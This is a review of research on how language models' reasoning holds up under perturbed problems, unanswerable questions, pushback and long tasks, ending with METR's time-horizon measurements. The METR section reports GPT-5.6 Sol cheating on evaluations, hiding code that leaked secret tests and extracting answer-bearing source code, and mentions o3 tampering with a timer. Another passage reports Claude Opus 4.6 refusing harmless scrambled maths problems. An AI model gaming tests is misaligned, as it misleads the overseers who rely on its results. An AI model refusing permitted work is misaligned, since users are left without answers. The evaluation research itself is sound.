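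The smaller drops may be due to chance. The researchers' significance test treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, although a score of 96% on 100 questions has a random error of about two points. They acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under a test, proposed by other researchers, that allows for this error.

A second experiment, GSM-NoOp, had far larger effects. It added details to problems that sound relevant but should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". o1-mini subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-mini's from 94.5% to 66.0%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather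 than reasoning logically.

A rerun in March 2026 supports a different explanation for the drop, which is that many of the added details were not truly irrelevant. Apple had not released its team's GSM-NoOp problems, so the rerun used Claude Opus 4.6 to add a distracting detail to 1,000 templated problems, of which 945 were usable. The scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each detail was truly irrelevant and approved only 117 of the 945. On those, the models lost between zero and two points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

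Many of the rejected details could reasonably affect the answer. One was that the same bags had held 8 kilograms each last season, which makes it unclear which weight to use. Adding that five rolls came out burnt would make the bakery problem similarly ambiguous, since a baker might not count burnt rolls as left to sell. A solver who subtracts them has made an assumption about the question rather than a reasoning error.

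GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its drop also disappeared, so newer models cannot fully explain the difference. However, a language model did the filtering. It may have wrongly classified as relevant some of the same details that mislead the tested models, and so removed some difficult but fair problems. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second checker, approved 36% of the details and often disagreed with GPT-5.5, but the drop was still close to zero on the problems Claude approved.

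Some of the 2024 failures were real. In one problem, o1-preview had to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices had been 10% lower last year. It took 10% off and answered $261.90, but the listed prices add up to $291.

### Small edits that require a new method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice that a familiar method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each of 279 problems, taken from the hardest in MATH, a collection of American competition problems. Both versions change only a few words and have new answers, but the simple version can be solved in the same way as the original, while the hard version requires a different, harder method. A second annotator checked every problem. The models were not allowed to use tools, because a short program can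 solve many of the problems by trying every case.

| Model | Original | Simple alteration | Hard alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |

o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard version than on the simple one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 22.6 points lower.

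The hard versions are harder for people as well, so a model with sound reasoning could still lose points. To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's wrong answers to hard versions of problems it had solved in an easier form. They attributed about 40% of these errors to memorization, meaning that the model assumed the original conditions or applied the original method without checking that it fitted. If that share held for all such errors, memorization would account for roughly eight of the 16.5 points. But 40% of 20 is only eight errors, so the true share could easily be 20% or 60%.

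One problem shows how the error happens. The original asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must each have sat next to the second. Three people in consecutive seats meet this condition in only two of their six possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It solved the hard version in half of 20 attempts, so it could distinguish the two conditions, but not reliably.

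### Easy problems that stay equally easy

The difficulty of the altered problems is less of a concern in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues. In a very short question, they gave the number of Alice's brothers (N) and sisters (M) and asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The numbers never exceed seven, and changing them doesn't make the problem harder. The researchers ran each version at least 30 times with each prompt.

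GPT-4 solved one version nearly every time and another almost never. The team also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls it had in total. Models that failed the original question usually answered these correctly whatever the numbers were, so they could read the text, follow the family relationships and add. Majority voting would not have helped on the versions with low success rates, because the most common answer was wrong.

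To test reasoning models, the researchers used lesser-known versions, including one about male and female friends. The table compares average accuracy on six variations of that problem with AIME 2024 scores.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 7.0% |
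| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek made the two "distilled" models by training smaller models to imitate R1-style reasoning. The larger one did far better on the AIME but almost never solved the friends problem, which suggests that it kept misreading the question in the same way. Reasoning models did much better on average than general ones, but the accuracy of most still varied greatly with the numbers in the problem. The accuracy of o3-mini and o1-preview varied only slightly and averaged above 70% across three problems of this type, though both models may have seen similar problems in training.

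This is strong evidence that a high AIME score does not guarantee success on an easy question. It is much weaker evidence of how common such weaknesses are, since the study covers only a handful of closely related problems. Nezhurina and colleagues name this lack of variety as a key limitation.

### The same problem in scrambled text

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed the text of AIME problems in 13 reversible ways that left the mathematics intact. Some changes reverse the order of the words or letters, others write the text back and forth through a grid, and others interleave two problems and ask for the answer to one. The prompt explains in plain English how to recover the original, except for the simplest change, which inserts "not not" before some words. Eight models attempted each AIME 2024 and 2025 problem 8 or 16 times.

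GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% on the altered text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B 47%. These percentages are apparently relative to each model's score on unaltered text, since some drops reach 100%. The type of change mattered even for strong models. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

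Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to attempt the scrambled problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around its rules. Whatever the cause, a refusal leaves the user without an answer, but it provides no evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

The open models' losses are also hard to interpret as failures of reasoning. Scrambling letters breaks up familiar tokens, so a model may fail before it reaches the mathematics. The researchers cut answers off at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. R1 used over 18,000 tokens on hard competition problems in plain text, so a model that must decode the problem first could reach the limit before it finishes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) adds that the benchmark uses ciphers and reversals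 at a single intensity, not the variation found in ordinary writing.

In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues left the problems unscrambled and asked models to solve several unrelated ones in one response, scoring only the last. This is closer to ordinary use, since people often put several questions in one message. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew, while the commercial models were less affected. The researchers attribute this drop to the model's earlier working, which they say draws attention away from the current problem. In the open models they examined, the middle and late layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems, but this does not prove that the misplaced attention caused the errors.

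### How much of the drop is memorization?

Memorization shows most clearly when a model does well on its training problems but loses that advantage after a trivial change. In MATH-Perturb, for example, MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. After simple alterations to the problems, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, which means that nearly all of its advantage on the training problems had come from having seen them.

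o1-mini shows no such pattern. It solved 93.9% of the training problems and 94.8% of the test problems, and simple alterations did not lower its overall score. The equal scores alone would not clear it, because both sets have been public since 2021 and it may have seen both. But it solved altered problems with new answers just as often, so it was not reciting remembered answers. Remembered methods are a different matter, as its errors on the hard versions suggest.

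Leaked problems can also make a weakness look fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after Nezhurina and colleagues published the Alice question, solved it almost every time but failed many variations of a similar question about Alice and Bob that was not yet public. To see whether training on the Alice question could cause this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. On most versions of the question, the model went from almost no correct answers to almost all correct, but it still did badly on the Alice and Bob problem. A leak could therefore have produced Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't show whether one occurred.

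Newer and stronger models generally lose less when testers make simple changes to problems. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier study, whose best model was GPT-4, found relative drops of 58% to 80% on altered MATH problems, while they saw no comparable drops. GPT-5.4's 3% loss on scrambled text is consistent with this, but these studies used different problems, so they do not measure a single trend. Reasoning does not always protect a model. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that perturbations lowered the quality of the reasoning as well as accuracy, and that reasoning helps mainly when the perturbation has not damaged the reasoning itself.

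*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes templates for altering olympiad problems in ways that still mislead strong models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro. The examples show that a model can solve a problem but fail on a variant of it, though not how often this happens. Entrants in the competition predict, partly from a model's internal activity, which of the problems it solved it will still solve after such changes. An early baseline was right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

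*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), which uses data from the competition, starts with problems that a model always solves and measures the largest drop in accuracy over seven kinds of rewrite. A drop of up to ten points counts as robust, one of 25 or more counts as "spurious", and anything in between is left unlabeled. Taking the largest of seven drops exaggerates fragility when there are few attempts. Suppose a model solves every version 95% of the time and gets ten attempts at each. The chance that at least one rewrite shows a drop of more than ten points is 47%, but the chance of a drop of 25 or more is only 8%. Leaving the middle range unlabeled therefore avoids many false alarms.

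### Problems that cannot be answered

If a problem lacks necessary information, the right response is to say so or ask for it. Researchers call this abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out a necessary fact. For example, one gives the dose of a dog's medicine per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rest on a false assumption, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. For the mathematics and science questions, the researchers often deleted everything before the final question.

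Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the general models they came from, even in mathematics and science. Giving s1.1 more thinking tokens improved its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Results for o1 at different effort levels were mixed. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall direction.

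Both of these reasoning models learned by imitating written reasoning, so their results do not show the effect of reinforcement learning. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The models became worse at abstaining after the reinforcement learning stage, which used verifiable rewards. Shi, Zhao and Song found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) that such training could cut refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%.

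This result is unsurprising given the training formula. An attempt that ends with "there is not enough information" gets the same negative advantage as a wrong number. If every training problem has an answer, abstaining is never rewarded, while a guess sometimes is. Shi and colleagues largely restored appropriate refusals by making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, with little loss of accuracy on the others. The cause seems to be the choice of training problems and rewards, not long reasoning itself.

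Models often detect that a problem is incomplete but answer it anyway. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a premise was missing, even though many had detected the omission early. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found internal signs that models could distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning traces than in the final answers.

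In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues found the same weakness in more recent small and medium-sized models. They compared reasoning and general models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The general models were better at abstaining. The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in the analysis, but the people had an easier task. They saw examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

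Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that penalizes them for continuing to reason after they have worked out whether information is missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and their reasoning traces became 44% shorter. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and came from the same collections as the test, so the models may have partly learned what such questions look like.

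AbstentionBench found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and general models do so without retraining. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that three models that process both images and text almost never abstained with ordinary prompts, but abstained much more often with a strongly worded instruction. Such tests need answerable questions too, since a model that always abstains would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones.

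### Pushback after a correct answer

The last kind of change comes after the model has answered. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions and challenged every correct answer with eight follow-up messages. In some messages they only asked whether the model was sure. In others they insulted it, claimed expertise, said that most people disagreed or proposed a particular wrong answer.

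Eight of the nine reasoning models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o on a score that penalizes early lapses most. The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the most correct answers before the pushback. DeepSeek-R1 barely passed the significance test, and its average accuracy during the pushback was 89.9%, lower than GPT-4o's 91.3%. GPT-4o was the only general model in the comparison, so the study cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

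Reasoning models differed widely in how many of their correct answers they kept through all eight rounds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b kept 95%, R1 60% and Claude 4.5 48%. Some newer versions kept fewer than older ones, with GPT-5.2 at 87% compared with 94% for GPT-5.1, and Grok-4.1 at 86% compared with 93% for Grok-3. Proposing a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective tactic against every model, and claiming expertise was generally the least effective.

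Li and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. In ordinary use, the person objecting is sometimes right, and a useful model then has to correct its answer. Measuring whether it does would require challenging wrong answers as well.

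## Tasks whose length can be varied

A tester can also make a problem longer while keeping each step equally easy. Suppose a model gets every step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. It will complete ten steps in about 90% of its attempts, 69 steps in about half of them and 500 steps in fewer than 1%. A small, constant error rate can therefore make success fall steeply as tasks get longer, even if no single step is too hard for the model.

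### How small errors add up

If p is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. The length H at which success falls to a chosen level s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 4 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

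Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can hide progress. Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score, but makes the longest task it can manage ten times as long.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. Reasoning models can break the last assumption by checking their work. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. But if its checks also turn one correct step in 200 into a wrong one, the length drops to about 116.

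Other departures from the formula make tasks harder to finish. A single step that the model gets right only half the time limits success on the whole task to 50%, however easy the other steps are. One mistake can also make the next more likely.

### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, used four adjustable puzzles with simple rules to find the point at which reasoning models fail. They wrote a simulator for each puzzle to check every move.

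| Puzzle | What the solver must do | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves: 24 for four of each color |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs |
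| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Depends on the starting stacks |

The main comparison was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model worked without tools, made 25 attempts at every size of puzzle, and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. The reasoning models' traces grew with the size of the puzzle until accuracy was about to collapse, then shrank, although the models had plenty of tokens left. This reversal was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini, which Apple tested separately, and weaker in Claude.

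Shojaee and colleagues at Apple then put the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The first wrong move also came at odd points. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and in River Crossing it went wrong after about four moves. The team concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning.

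The collapse in Tower of Hanoi looks sudden partly because size is measured in disks, and each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. A model with exactly that accuracy on every move would still appear to collapse, solving 43% of puzzles with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

A constant error rate does not explain why Claude went wrong earlier with twelve disks than with ten in Apple's tests. At a constant error rate, the models would also have solved an eleven-move River Crossing puzzle more than 90% of the time, but they mostly failed. These failures probably come from planning, because choosing the next crossing requires looking ahead. Shojaee and colleagues add that large River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, and therefore in the training data.

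### What critics said and how Apple replied

The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argues that Apple's tests did not distinguish limits on reasoning from limits on output. Its human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Apple answered this and other criticisms in a revised version of its paper.

The objection about output length is correct for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. If each move takes about ten tokens, a twelve-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk solution takes about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Apple also instructed models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking, so even a twelve-disk solution might not have fitted. Apple removed all puzzles with more than twelve disks in the revised version. But an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600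 tokens, and models were already failing at that size, typically around move 40. Output limits therefore explain some of the zero scores on the largest puzzles, but not why models started failing on smaller ones.

The *Comment* also suggests that models have some awareness of their own limits. This could explain the shorter traces on large puzzles, because a model might judge a list of several thousand moves to be impractical and stop early. This explanation is less convincing for puzzles that take only a few dozen moves.

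Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three people, six or more pairs cannot cross without breaking the rules, so a model that correctly gave up on such a puzzle would still have scored zero. Apple now reports only puzzles with up to five pairs. The mistake hardly changes the result, since most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs.

Other critics attributed the collapse to the random choice of tokens, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. Apple reran R1 at temperature zero to test this. The model collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine, so randomness was not the cause.

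One objection concerns the form of the answer. A few lines of code can print the correct moves for any number of disks, and the *Comment* reports that leading models could write such a program for a puzzle far too long for them to solve move by move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that these programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of a model's ability to work through a problem. They compare the critics to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand because software can do them.

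The two sides are measuring different abilities, since a program shows that a model knows the method and a list of moves shows that it can carry the method out. For someone who wants the puzzle solved, the program is the better answer. In Apple's experiment, supplying the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi made no difference, which suggests that not knowing the method was not the main obstacle.

Even after these corrections, the reasoning models of early 2025 still failed well within their output limits and could not reliably solve a River Crossing puzzle of eleven moves. The claim of a fundamental barrier to reasoning is much weaker. It rests on a few models from one period and four kinds of puzzle, and at least part of the collapse looks like ordinary errors adding up.

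### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt includes a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "river" is 41 and "stone" is −17, the total goes from 0 to 41 to 24. The model gets the plan from the words and the knowledge from the dictionary, so the test measures only whether it can keep going without a mistake.

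The researchers first gave open models from Alibaba and Google one word per turn and had them answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although their first-turn scores were nearly identical.

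The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline was not just old errors carried forward. They considered two possible causes, the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

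Both causes lowered accuracy. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start. It fell further as the researchers put more errors into the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but still got worse when it contained mistakes. Self-conditioning probably happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more of them.

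Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show this effect and were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. Working out each turn afresh may also have helped, since the software removed their earlier reasoning traces and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models with thinking turned off, which supports the second explanation. If it is right, a system that keeps earlier reasoning in the context may not get the same protection.

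Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. The last column below shows the error rate per step that this implies, assuming every step has the same error rate and steps fail independently.

| Model, with thinking | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
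| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

On a test of single steps, these models would score between 99.8% and 99.99%, so their scores would barely differ. Without written reasoning, even the large general models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not complete more than six steps, while R1, which writes out its reasoning, completed more than 100. Majority voting helped little, so here too one long chain of reasoning was more useful than many separate attempts.

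GPT-5, released two months after Apple's paper, carried out 2,176 simple steps without tools, more than the 2,047 moves needed to solve an eleven-disk Tower of Hanoi. This suggests that the collapse at eight or nine disks is a weakness of particular models. The tasks are different, though, so the result does not prove that GPT-5 could solve the eleven-disk puzzle.

Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The model never has to choose among many possible actions or recover from a mistake. The sum can also be split into parts and added in any order, which is not true of most long projects. However, they found self-conditioning in more realistic tests too, including GAIA.

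### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Thinking longer does not always help a model answer correctly. Several studies of mathematics problems have found that accuracy tends to be lower where reasoning traces are longer, but this alone does not show that length causes errors, because hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers. To find out whether it does, a tester has to vary the amount of thinking on the same question or examine what happens inside the trace.

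Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often reached the correct solution to small puzzles early and then went on to explore wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the correct solution tended to appear late, after several failures. Stopping the model early would thus save tokens on small puzzles but make it much less likely to solve medium-sized ones.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which more reasoning leads to more wrong answers. They include simple counting questions with irrelevant details, prediction problems with misleading clues, and logic puzzles with many conditions. The term "inverse scaling" comes from earlier research on model size, which found that larger models sometimes did worse because they were better at picking up undesirable patterns and misleading signals. Longer reasoning may have a similar effect because it gives a model more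 opportunities to use details it should ignore.

The researchers created these tasks in order to produce the effect, so they show that it exists but not how common it is in ordinary use. On most of the tests described so far, more reasoning effort raised scores or left them unchanged. (Long working can also cause a model to lose sight of constraints on its answer, which is a separate problem.)

### How METR measures a time horizon

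Programming projects don't have a clear number of steps as puzzles and sums do, so METR, the nonprofit that found o3 tampering with a timer, measures their length by how long they take skilled people. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the AI's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

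METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, P, to the human time, t:

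ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β describes how quickly its success falls with each doubling of task length. When P is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α is 3 and β is 0.6, with time in minutes, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. At 80% success, the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the horizon is about six and a half minutes.

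METR requires each task to be a single piece of work that is hard to divide. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this standard, the long sums in Sinha and colleagues' study would not count as long tasks.

o3's horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures relayed by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The o3 figure comes from an older set of tasks, so comparing the two numbers directly gives only a rough idea of the growth.

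### From half the time to nearly every time

Few people would give a week's work to an assistant that fails half the time, so horizons for higher success rates matter too. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work, the formula for step errors would convert its 50% horizon into horizons for higher success rates. A 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean a failure rate of about 2.5% per hour. The agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes.

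The 80% horizons METR measured are shorter than this. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists them for six models from METR's data file. The table's middle column shows what a constant failure rate would predict, and the first two rows use the figures that tdo relayed.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
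| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 95 min | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 114 min | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 232 min | 70 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 124 min | 90 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 110 min | 54 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 336 min | about 186 min |

All eight measured horizons are shorter than predicted, though the margins of error are wide and for some models include the predicted value. A constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured fraction is between about a quarter and a tenth. If the same ratios applied to the 27-hour figure, the 80% horizon would be roughly between two and a half and six and a half hours.

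The choice of success rate can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini's 80% horizon is 20 minutes longer. The difference at 80% could easily be due to chance, so a buyer who needs dependable work has little reason to prefer Opus on these figures.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons probably exists mainly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, and found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would all have succeeded on fewer than 2% of the tasks. An agent that lacks a skill will also fail the short tasks that need it, which lowers the 80% horizon.

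METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could completely change the result. The 23-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, and probably an optimistic one. Extending METR's own curve to 99%, with the same steepness as for the models that Metavert lists, reduces a 27-hour horizon to between 1 and 13 minutes. No one has enough data to say which figure is closer to the true value.

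### How far to trust the hours

A time horizon is calculated from how long tasks take humans, and many of these times are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that for 29% of METR's 228 tasks, the "human time" is an expert's estimate because METR had no usable measurements. They also dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily each time a task doubles in length, and instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems. For these systems, difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

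Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch also makes o3's 80% horizon of 20 minutes less precise than it looks, because where success hardly changes with task length, a small change in an agent's results can shift its 80% horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

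A reanalysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this distinction between the trend and the individual figures. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, because it makes the tasks look longer. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people timed would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, but this has not been tested.

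The choice of analysis matters more for recent models. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models (METR, 2026). Recent models succeed on most of the available tasks, so their horizons depend on a few long tasks.

### Cheating and the shortage of long tasks

METR's hardest recent problem has been cheating. Its software and staff search the runs for agents that exploited a flaw in the test or used a forbidden method, and several people review the suspicious runs. METR counts a run with confirmed cheating as a failure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another,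 it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. The problem also affects other models. On tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had originally passed, according to Metavert's summary of a METR report.

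Only five of the 228 tasks in the older set take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work to time two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks.

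Kinniment and colleagues used new tasks that extend the range, but they also warn in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Tasks with automatic scoring are tidier than most jobs. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people, rather than a program, judge the quality of the whole result. It also compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours.

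Some commentators think this makes the hours a misleading guide to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the extrapolated horizons from a different index of capability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but a large gap would fit METR's findings about messy tasks.

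METR has also begun to test work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks in the November update. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

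## Tests of instruction following and what rewording does to the scores

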